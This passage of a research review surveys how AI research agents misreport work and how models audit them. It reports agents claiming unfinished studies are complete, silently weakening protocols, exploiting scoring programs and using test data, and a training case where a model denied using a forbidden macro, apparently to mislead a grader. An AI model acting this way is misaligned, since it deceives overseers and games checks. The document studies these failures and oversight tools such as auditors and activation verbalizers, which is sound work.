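| What major weaknesses would a reviewer raise? | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Is it near the original paper in quality and impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The perfect agreement about shortcomings in the first row does not show that the grading model would recognise a successful paper, because the model failed every paper at the scientific bar. The scientists were also not asked to trace numbers to logs, so the study did not test the integrity verdicts, which are the best-known result. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) regraded 30 of the submissions with a different model, which passed 12 at the integrity gate, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The figure of 21 therefore depends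 on the grading model, although both models ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open-weight ones) in the same order.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

A wrong number in an agent's paper may be invented or may be a real result from a different experiment. To tell these apart, Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors, not results. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right source. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as the value of something else, and six did not appear at all. The table lists some of the 47.

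| In the paper | In the agent's files |
| --- | --- |
| Fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | Fidelity of the baseline |
| Error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | A standard deviation from a different test |
| 1.57 times as many quantum gates | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| Encoder result of 0.1000 | A training setting |

Searching the files for a number does not catch such errors. The value 0.1000 appears 24 times in that agent's files, and a plain search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the label of each matching entry in the files. Its score is

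k / √(n·u)

where n is the number of content words around the number in the paper, k is how many of them also occur in the entry's label, and u is the number of different words in the two together. Suppose the sentence has eight such words and the label has four. If they share three words, u is 9 and the score is 3/√72, or 0.35. If they share one, u is 11 and the score is 0.11. The program requires at least 0.12.

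It also tests ten *decoys*, which are slightly altered values such as 0.1002 and 0.0998, and certifies the original number only if that number scores higher than all of them. This guards against chance matches in files with so many similar numbers that almost any value would match.

The best match for 0.1000 was the training setting, with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify it. In another paper, an entropy of 0.8749 bits matched the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". That match scored 0.38, higher than every decoy, so the program certified it. The human labels agreed with the program in both cases.

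Of the 85 numbers that the program certified, 78 were traceable. But most of the numbers it did not certify were traceable too. It often missed these because a sentence reported several values, which diluted the overlap. A failure to certify is therefore a reason to check the files rather than evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence accepted nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven.

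Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that misattribution is a major failure mode and that numbers with no source are the minority. Their ratio of 47 to six overstates how much more common misattribution is. When they altered numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. An invented number would usually match something too, and could then be counted as a real value in the wrong place. The gate multiplier of 1.57 may have been invented, since it is hard to see why an agent would copy it from a timer. A coincidental match is much less plausible where the baseline's fidelity was reported for the proposed method.

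The official grading may miss some inaccurate numbers, because its criteria test only two or three numbers or groups of numbers per paper. The program certified an average of 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's, even though Opus 5.5 had done well on integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 reports its headline results correctly and the rest less carefully, but they labelled too few of its numbers to confirm this.

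### Claim drift

A number can come from the right run and still not support the conclusion, if the run tested something other than the method in the paper. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this *claim drift* and defines it as an unresolved mismatch between a claim that a study presents as supported and the sources, code or experiments behind it. For example, an agent might propose adding a correction to an existing traffic-forecasting model but write code that replaces the model. A good score from that code would not be evidence for the proposed correction. If the agent updates its description and conclusion to match the code, the change is an ordinary revision rather than drift.

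Wang and colleagues check whether the cited source supports a research idea, whether the code implements it, and whether the experiment supports the conclusion. Their system, XCIENTIST, keeps linked records of these steps. They compared it with three other research systems on three machine-learning tasks, using an audit rate that counts both confirmed mismatches and claims the auditors could not verify. The rate was 3.6% to 16.7% for XCIENTIST and 10% to 100% for the others.

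Most of that gap comes from missing records. InternAgent-1.5 scored 100% in one category, but all 16 claims there were unverifiable rather than confirmed mismatches. Across all categories, the first audit confirmed mismatches in three of 362 checks for XCIENTIST and left 26 unresolved. For the other systems, it confirmed mismatches in 14 of 344 checks and left 172 unresolved.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra search for more evidence on the unresolved cases. For the other systems, it found support in 113 of the 172 unresolved cases and a mismatch in 34. This brought the other systems' confirmed mismatches to 48 of 344 (14%), compared with four of 362 (1%) for XCIENTIST. However, the developers were auditing their own system, and human reviewers changed six of the 20 labels they checked, mostly because they found further records.

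### Unfinished studies reported as finished

In September 2026, Sina's news article *AI科学家会撒谎吗* (2026) ("Do AI scientists lie?") reported that twelve leading models failed most of 97 research tasks. The test comes from *FrontierChallenge* (2026), by the Apodex Team, which also develops a research model. The tasks come from fields such as quantum chemistry and materials analysis, and each has fixed input data and a list of required outputs. The best two configurations, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, each completed 20 tasks (20.6%). The team's own model completed 10.3% or 12.4%, depending on the harness, according to *Apodex 1.1* (2026), so the test does not seem designed to favor it.

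Among failed runs that used the Claude Code harness, 75.5% ended with a statement that the work was complete, compared with 90.1% of successful runs, according to Sina. The statement is therefore almost worthless as evidence of completion. If an agent completes 20.6% of its tasks and these two rates apply to it, a report of completion raises the chance that the work is complete to only about 24%. Some of the failed runs were nearly finished, since a single missing item counts as failure, but the article also reports completion claims in 61.2% of the runs that scored below 50 out of 100.

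To see what agents do when a study becomes difficult, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, audited 30 attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers with ABE-Ralph, a system that writes down the required method, data and measurements before work begins. Although 93% of the runs executed reliably, only 13 of the 30 passed all the system's checks. Sixteen were unfinished, and in six the agent had weakened the protocol without saying so, for example by using less data or training for fewer steps. A run could have more than one problem.

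In one run, a download failed, so the agent trained a model from scratch instead of using the pretrained one the study required, which invalidated the comparison. In another, a text generator would not compile, so the agent replaced it with a lookup for exact matches, which reproduced the expected scores without any training. In four runs, the code ran correctly and the numbers were real, but the experiments were too small for the method's advantage to appear, so the results did not support the conclusion, which reversed the original finding.

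### Gap-filling, bugs and the pursuit of a score

Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, sort such problems into 14 classes of research integrity violation.

| Stage | Classes |
| --- | --- |
| Idea | Presenting known work as new; claiming novelty without a proper search |
| Literature | Fabricating a citation or its details; citing a real source for something it does not support |
| Experiment | Breaking a stated constraint; fabricating a result; leaving out unfavourable results; designing a test that favours the method; changing the design after seeing results; using test data to shape the method; exploiting the scoring program; altering the scoring program |
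| Paper | Misdescribing work that was really done; overstating a result or contribution |

A fabricated result is one that no run produced. If the run exists but the paper describes it wrongly, the error counts as "misdescribing". Siow and colleagues call this "scientific reporting manipulation", but their definition does not require intent.

A detector that uses language models found 3,964 violations in 300 runs, and only one run had none. Misdescribed work and overstated results made up 57.6% of the total. In one case, an agent tested its choice of image classifiers by repeating the selection on 40 resamples of the data. One classifier was picked 38 times, but two others were picked only 25 and 22 times. The agent later added a fourth classifier without repeating the test, then wrote that the selected core of classifiers had appeared in more than 90% of the resamples.

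The totals are approximate. The detector's findings were 87% correct when checked against expert labels on 60 other runs, which would imply about 500 false alarms among the 3,964. Siow and colleagues also left test answers where agents could reach them and did not enforce the stated limits on time and computing, because they wanted to observe violations. Agents in a locked-down system would have fewer opportunities to break the rules.

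The classes describe the errors, not their causes. When a paper's text matches usual practice but the log does not, the most likely cause is a prior filling a gap. In *Into the Unknown*, graders found one paper that reported 400 training epochs when the logs showed 320, and another that reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. Fabricated citations fit the same pattern. Citation errors of one kind or the other appeared in 76.1% of the runs in which an agent carried out a whole study.

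An experiment by Siow and colleagues supports this explanation. They repeated 60 runs with a monitor that pointed out violations while the agent was working. The average number of violations left at the end of a run fell from 14.9 to 9.4, and fabricated citations, misused citations and misdescribed work accounted for most of the reduction. Agents can correct such errors by checking the source or the log, so at least some of the errors arose because the agent had not done so.

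Other failures were ordinary bugs, which can be explained without a prior. Claude Fable 5's launch script left out four runs. In one of the ABE-Ralph runs, the agent computed the correct scores but saved them under non-standard names, so an automatic check reported an error.

Other failures occur because agents pursue a score. In 88% of RIDAR's runs on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the agent used test data to shape its method or exploited the scoring program. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another test, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no disclosure. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluators removed the selection that the task did not allow. Agents doing alignment research have also produced scores that did not carry over to new conditions.

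Many cases have more than one cause. A bug kept the text generator from compiling, but the lookup that replaced it helped the score. An agent may write "ten seeds" to fill a gap, or because the task asked for ten. A misattributed number can be a copying mistake, or the model may have picked the value that best suited the sentence. A reader can use the logs to establish that a statement is false, but often can't tell from them why the agent made it.

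### Findings that laboratory work has confirmed

Agents have also made real discoveries. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that several AI systems have produced findings that laboratory experiments then confirmed. The improved coupling reaction from OpenAI and Molecule.one is a similar case in chemistry, because human chemists repeated representative reactions by hand.

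These successes are compatible with the failures reported in *Into the Unknown*. A laboratory experiment tests the hypothesis itself, so a confirmed finding can stand even if the agent's manuscript misstates how many seeds it used. In Burger's terms, the evidence came from the laboratory, which tested an idea the agent supplied. But the confirmed cases do not show how often agents' proposals succeed, because people choose which proposals to test and are more likely to publicise those that work. Fang and colleagues describe the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as still often anecdotal.

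Results are also easier to check in some fields than in others. In mathematics and program search, a computer can often verify a candidate solution as soon as an agent produces it, and such methods have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. Biological experiments are slow and expensive and may give only a partial answer, so laboratories can test only a small share of what agents propose. Readers can judge the rest only from the agent's paper and any logs it kept.

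## AI systems as reviewers and auditors of research

Language models also grade, review and audit research, including papers that other models wrote. A model in any of these roles is a *model judge*, as GPT-6 Astra was in *Into the Unknown*. It may judge a finished manuscript, compare the manuscript's claims with the code and logs, or look for faults in the data. These tasks need different evidence, and a model that does one well may do another badly.

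### Judging a manuscript from its text

A model that reads only the manuscript can check whether the argument is consistent and whether the claims resemble those in other papers, but not whether the experiments took place. If an agent ran nine seeds but wrote "ten", a reviewing model that learned from the same papers as the agent will also rate ten as more typical than nine. Similarly, a checker trained on two-pixel images like (9, 1) would not flag a reconstruction of (9, 1), even if it was wrong.

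*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which models searched manuscripts for errors serious enough to need a published correction. No model found more than 21.1% of them, and at most 6.1% of the problems a model reported were among the known errors. Those models are now old. Dong also cites work by Luo and colleagues, whose model auditor found flaws in AI-run projects far more reliably when it had the projects' logs and code as well as their papers.

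An AI judge may also favour its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models for the research group Epoch AI on tasks that its staff do. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and models preferred their own output to better human work. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), so the preference may differ for scientific papers. The result is still a reason to distrust an agent's review of its own draft, because the agent may stop revising too early.

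### AI reviews at conferences

Submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and other AI conferences have also grown quickly. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at one of them, AAAI-26, in which each of 22,977 papers received a review labelled as AI-generated. The system could run code and search the web, and it cost less than a dollar per paper. It gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers.

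In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to dwell on minor issues. Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught.

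The survey was voluntary and measured opinions. In a separate test, Biswas and colleagues planted errors in published papers, and their system found substantially more of them than a model simply asked for a review. Human reviewers also often miss such errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

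Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argue that current AI systems should not write reviews. They studied the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, where a detector had labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews as AI-generated. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Expectations shared by the AI reviewers would produce this pattern, but so would noisy human scoring, which lowers any correlation with human scores.

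Their rewriting experiment is more direct evidence. They gave a language model each paper's source text and its AI review, and asked it to rewrite the paper. AI reviewers scored the rewritten versions 0.45 points higher on average, although the research was the same, so their scores depended partly on how the papers were written.

Kim and colleagues worked with the organisers of ICML 2026 to compare two policies in a randomised experiment. One banned reviewers from using language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to evaluate the paper. The acceptance rates were almost identical, at 27.0% and 26.5%. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported a prohibited use. Many reviewers therefore broke the rules being tested, and the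 experiment gives little indication of what would happen if models were allowed to judge papers.

### References that do not exist

Checking whether a cited paper exists is easier than checking whether an argument is sound. In May 2026 *The Lancet* published a letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who had screened 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers for references to nonexistent work. They found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references they checked were to nonexistent work.

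Fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, National Business Daily reported in an interview with Topaz. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 2,828 papers was affected in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

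The papers contained about 125 million references, and the team's system verified 97.1 million of them. It used a language model for part of the screening and had to separate invented papers from typing errors and shortened titles. Independent human reviewers then checked the results. Topaz put the system's accuracy at 91%, which presumably means that 91% of the flagged references were fabricated, since Practical Neurology notes that the validation estimated precision but not recall. The figure cannot apply to all 97.1 million references, because a 9% error rate would mean nearly nine million mistakes.

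On that reading, about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references were false alarms, or 1.5 per 10,000 papers. If these were spread evenly over the period, they could explain a good part of the 2023 rate but almost none of the 2026 rate, so the increase looks real. Nobody knows how many fabricated references the system missed, and it excluded references without an identifier in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers.

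The steepest rise began in mid-2024. Topaz points out that this timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, allowing for the months it takes to publish a paper, but the audit could not determine the cause. Paper mills and deliberate misconduct are other possibilities. Topaz started the project after an AI tool added a false reference to a commentary Topaz was writing. Topaz missed it when checking the references, but a journal editor caught it.

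The fabricated references often name real researchers in the field, so a reviewer who judges them by plausibility will tend to accept them. A database search can detect fabricated references however plausible they look, but it cannot show whether a real paper supports the claim that cites it.

### Finding altered claims in an agent's records

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested how well models can check an agent's claims against its records. They had three research agents each classify stars that vary in brightness, then extracted 50 claims from each final report and altered 25 of them, mostly to make the work look better, for example by raising a score or deleting a warning. An auditing model had to label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The team repeated this with five different selections of claims.

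The three agents kept different kinds of records. DiscoveryAgent, the team's own system, saved a checkpoint after every query, with a readable summary and the matching version of the code. Kosmos supplied 50 separate bundles of notebooks, transcripts and results. The third, a general coding agent, left its logs, code and results in one unstructured working directory.

The strongest auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an F1 score of 0.965 (1 is perfect) on DiscoveryAgent's records. Two other versions of the model, Terra and Luna, scored almost as high. All three scored lower on the records of Kosmos and the coding agent, but Terra and Luna dropped more, so well-organised records helped those two most.

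Without any records, Sol's score fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent's report, 0.135 for Kosmos's and 0.315 for the coding agent's. Labelling every claim as misrepresented would have scored 0.667. If at least half of the claims Sol flagged were altered, a score of 0.268 means it found only four or five of the 25 altered claims. From the report alone, the rest looked acceptable, or at least not clearly false.

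Some audits missed errors even though the evidence was in the files. One altered claim about Kosmos's work raised the share of stars with data in a particular colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught it, because the summary pointed to another file for the true value. All three audits of another claim missed the removal of a warning from the coding agent's report. The warning was that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data, and the evidence for this was scattered across separate experiments.

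Queen and colleagues were testing their own system, and half of the claims in the test were false, a much higher share than an auditor would usually face. They also note that the test measures agreement with the records, not scientific correctness. If an agent's code contains a bug, its records and its report can both show the same wrong result.

The auditor did find one serious error that nobody had planted. In a separate protein project, it traced some of DiscoveryAgent's predictions to a download of the held-out test data, which the agent had been told not to use. The researchers returned to a checkpoint from before the download, blocked such access and reran the later work.

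They also gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour to find errors in an AI-written paper with 36 planted ones. Four had only the paper and code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the agent's checkpoints and an AI auditor, and found an average of 3.5 each, only about a tenth of the total. The first group could not use any AI tools, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the auditor from that of the checkpoints.

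### Code, results and data

In November 2026 Dong reported three preregistered studies of CrossAudit, an audit system. Dong fixed the hypotheses and analysis before calling the models. CrossAudit has a model from one company check work by a model from another, and uses ordinary programs for anything they can verify. In the table, the auditing model is GPT-5.6 Terra. It read each piece of code eight times and each results or data item four times, and a single objection serious enough to block the work counted as a flag.

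| What the auditor checked | Checker | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code, with the whole problem as the task | Model | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Code, with one step as the task | Model | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Results that disagree with the records | Program | 49 of 49 | 0 of 74 |
| Results altered everywhere | Program | 0 of 25 | 0 of 74 |
| Results altered everywhere | Model | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 |
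| Data | Program | 92 of 140 | 0 of 140 |
| Data | Model | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |

In the code study, a small Claude model wrote programs for individual steps of research problems, and programs counted as correct if they passed tests written by scientists. The first instructions described the whole problem, and the auditor sometimes objected that a single step did not solve it. Rewording the instructions nearly halved the false alarms but also lowered the share of faulty programs that the auditor caught.

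With the new wording and a single reading, the auditor flagged 61.7% of faulty programs and 19.8% of correct ones. If one program in ten were faulty, only about a quarter of the programs it flagged would be faulty. Its true performance may be somewhat better, because some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions.

Dong also had the Claude model audit its own programs. With the new wording, it flagged about 26% of the faulty programs and 18% of the correct ones, so its flags barely distinguished between them. Self-preference may explain this, but the two auditors also differed in ability and sampling settings.

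In 49 items in the results study, the report, the results file and the log disagreed, and a program that traces each number to its source caught every one. In the other 25, Dong had put the same wrong number in all three places, so the program had no discrepancy to find. The model usually caught these by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of its 23 correct flags rested on faulty calculations.

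Of the 12 supposedly sound items that the model flagged, eight had real defects that Dong had accidentally introduced while building the test, which leaves four false alarms in 74. Anyone measuring an auditor's false-alarm rate therefore needs to read the flags on these items before counting them as mistakes.

For the data study, Dong took samples of 120 rows from four physical-science tables and planted faults in half of the samples. The program followed rules written from the tables' documentation. The program and the model missed different faults, and together they flagged 112 of the 140 faulty samples. In one, the model flagged a mean radius of 1.6 picometres as impossible for three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres. Dong had converted the mean to ångströms without changing the unit label. The model missed all 20 samples with duplicated rows and all 20 with one shuffled column.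 Detecting these faults requires comparing many rows.

In the results and data studies, Dong planted the faults, and the files were small. Only models judged whether a finding was sound. The studies are better evidence that programs and models miss different errors than of how many errors either would catch in a real project.

### Errors in the answer key

A model can also be right when it disagrees with an expert. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tests models on research problems in theoretical physics that their authors had solved but never published. An automatic grader compares only the final answers. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra at first solved nearly 90% of the 50 problems. When the researchers showed it the human solutions to some problems it had supposedly got wrong, it still answered that the humans were mistaken.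 The Chinese site Huxiu reports that several of the authors checked their own work and found small errors. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

Such errors are common in some physics tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that human experts audited 202 questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and attributed 86 failures to the benchmark, four to the grading and eight to the models. On a smaller test in condensed matter theory, experts found errors in 30 of 50 questions. A judge that trusted these answer keys would mark many correct answers as wrong.

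Astra's objections were useful because it had worked out the answers itself and the authors could check the calculations. When a model objects to a manuscript's claim about an experiment, readers have much less to check unless they also have the logs and data.

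## Language models that describe the inside of other models

An agent's logs record what it did but often not why. Some alignment researchers look for the reasons in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it processes text. A verbalizer turns these numbers into sentences. The sentences are fluent and often useful, but many are false.

### Why researchers want activations in words

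A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of typically thousands of numbers that encodes what the model has computed so far. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares activations to neural activity in the brain. Unlike a brain scanner, a computer can record every number in an activation exactly, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean.

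Alignment researchers want to know what a model represents internally because its output can leave out something important. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a line to its script stating that it had not. From the model's activations, a verbalizer described it as trying to mislead a grader, which the model's output never mentioned. This description reveals attempted deception if it is accurate, but the verbalizer could have invented it.

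### Training a model to answer questions about activations

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains a verbalizer to answer questions about another model's activations. The researcher first gives the inspected model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and records its activations during a conversation. The instruction supplies the answer to a question like "What is the assistant's tone?" The researcher then inserts the activations into the verbalizer, which is usually a copy of the inspected model, and trains it to answer the question correctly.

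*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) adds two kinds of training task. In the first, the verbalizer answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the second, it receives the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts the tokens just before or after them. The second task needs no labels, so any text can serve as training data. The full training set has about a million examples.

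The verbalizer's prompt contains placeholder tokens for the activations. At each placeholder, the software adds the recorded activation v to the verbalizer's own activation h, after rescaling v to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The resulting *activation oracle* can answer questions it was not trained on, but its answers may not be based on what the inspected model has computed. Training it to predict nearby tokens teaches it to recover the prompt, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that alone. The question can also suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may guess. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and found that the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

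### From an activation to text and back

A *natural language autoencoder* describes a model's activations without needing questions about them. Its verbalizer turns an activation into a short description, and its reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Both are made from copies of the inspected model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start by having Claude read snippets of text and guess what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses from the activation of the last token, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the guesses. After this warm start, the two parts train together in a loop:

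1. The verbalizer receives an activation h, without the text, and writes several descriptions of it.
2. The reconstructor reads each description and produces an activation ĥ.
3. Each description earns a reward that is higher when ‖h − ĥ‖² is smaller, and the verbalizer becomes more likely to write descriptions like the best ones.
4. The reconstructor also adjusts, to bring ĥ closer to h.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

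FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The loop resembles a data-consistency check, with the reconstructor as the forward model. Unlike an MRI scanner's forward model, which comes from physics, the reconstructor is trained on the verbalizer's own descriptions, and the reward does not require those descriptions to be true.

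### Knowledge that only the inspected model has

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether verbalizers report anything that a reader could not get from the prompt. In their first control, Li and colleagues gave a model the prompt and the question but no activations, which resembles the generator-only baselines in brain decoding. The questions came from a test used in earlier work and asked for facts such as a country's currency.

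With Llama 3.1 8B, the LatentQA method and a model given only the text both answered 64% of the questions correctly on average. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model did better, at 68% against 61%. Li and colleagues also trained a network to reconstruct the prompt from Llama's activations, and a model that answered from these imperfect reconstructions also averaged 64%. A good score on this test is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer extracts anything beyond the prompt.

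For a harder test, they trained the inspected model on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a home country and a favourite food. The verbalizer had not seen the biographies, and the prompts did not contain the answers. In the first version of the test, the attributes fitted stereotypes about each person's name. The second shuffled the attributes among the people, and the third used made-up names and attributes. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six attributes. Patchscopes is an older method that inserts an activation into a model that has not been trained for the task.

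| Method | Stereotyped | Shuffled | Made-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 15.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Patchscopes | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| LatentQA method | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0% |

The LatentQA method did well only when the answer could be guessed from the name. On the shuffled data, its answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched the facts the inspected model had learned. Patchscopes scored higher on that data partly because it gets one attempt per layer, which makes a correct answer by chance likely when there are few possible answers.

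Li and colleagues then reversed the test by training the verbalizer, but not the inspected model, on the made-up biographies. A faithful verbalizer should have failed, but the LatentQA method got 27% of the attributes right. Some of these may be guesses, since a model trained on the biographies can learn which answers are common. Either way, the answers must have come from the verbalizer's own training, just as the difference between the two pixels came from the training images.

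Karvonen and colleagues got a more favourable result with their own version of the shuffled test. Their oracles reached about 14% on open models, up from about 5% without training, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles had never seen the biographies, so at least some of the information must have come from the inspected model. The activations may also contain only part of the biographical information. In a related test, Li's group trained a simple classifier directly on the activations, and it reached only about 25%.

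### False claims and useful themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often their autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 *confabulates*, or makes false claims about the text the model was reading. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each description and compare them with the text. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that 64% of claims about the theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about specific details. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a well-known chronicle that the text did not mention. A prior that captures the topic but not the particular text would produce this kind of error.

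True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to judge single claims. The same verbalizer wrote all the descriptions and could repeat a mistake, which weakens recurrence as evidence. Neither result covers claims about what the model was thinking, which cannot be checked against the text.

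Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking them by other means. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the model used it, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They then found training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. In Burger's terms, these examples were the evidence for an idea that came from the verbalizer.

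They also argue that the tool can detect when a model suspects a test but doesn't mention it in its response. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any of them indicated a test. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 safety and capability tests, and on seven of those, no response mentioned a suspected test. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. It also rose or fell as expected when they altered the model's activations to strengthen or weaken its representation of being tested. These results are good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but they don't show that any single description is accurate.

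### Confabulation that grows with training

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, separate how useful a description is from how accurate it is. They used one language model as three judges:

- the first sees only the description and answers questions about the text or predicts what comes next;
- the second compares each claim with the text;
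- the third looks for unclear, contradictory or repetitive writing.

For four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. The first judge could still use the same descriptions to pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One text gave the real name of a performer, Jonn Hart. The description correctly indicated that a real name came next but gave three wrong names.

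Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner also found that the share of accurate claims fell during training, from 21% to 7.6%. But in the Claude autoencoders, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. The open models in these two studies are probably much smaller than Claude, which may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this.

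Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation is an arrow of length 1 that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" is true and rules out two of the four directions. The reconstructor has to return a single arrow of length 1, and because right and left are equally likely, any arrow it returns has an average squared error of 2. The average error would also be 2 without the description, so the description does not increase the reward, even though it is true and informative.

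Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy arrow points between right and up, the description "horizontal" now helps because it rules out up. The reward combines the errors over many noise levels.

| Inspected model | False or unsupported claims, standard training | With Flow-NLA | True continuation chosen, standard training | With Flow-NLA |
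| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 96.0% | 95.4% |

Flow-NLA also reduced writing defects by a third to a half and kept most of the usefulness, although predictions of how the model would respond got slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus. Most claims still had no support in the text. The new reward does not measure truth either, so it can still favour a false statement that helps the reconstructor. The judge skipped claims about the model's hidden reasoning, so these percentages do not cover the claims that matter most to alignment researchers.

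### A good reconstruction from false sentences

An image can fit every measurement and still show a vessel that does not exist. Zhang and Turner tested whether an activation can likewise be rebuilt from false sentences. They repeated the warm start for Qwen2.5-7B but told Claude to make every statement false. After the full training, 99.3% of this autoencoder's claims were false, yet it explained 68% of the variance. An autoencoder that started from honest guesses explained 70%, and over 90% of its claims were also false.

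One possible reason is that a few true words provide most of the information the reconstructor uses. Given a text about strength training that broke off at "exer", the autoencoder trained on falsehoods described a book about exercise, but it quoted the final fragment correctly. An autoencoder warm-started on only the last paragraph of each guess, which covers the end of the text, explained 67% of the variance. Another possibility is that the false statements vary with the text in a regular way, so the reconstructor can learn them as a code.

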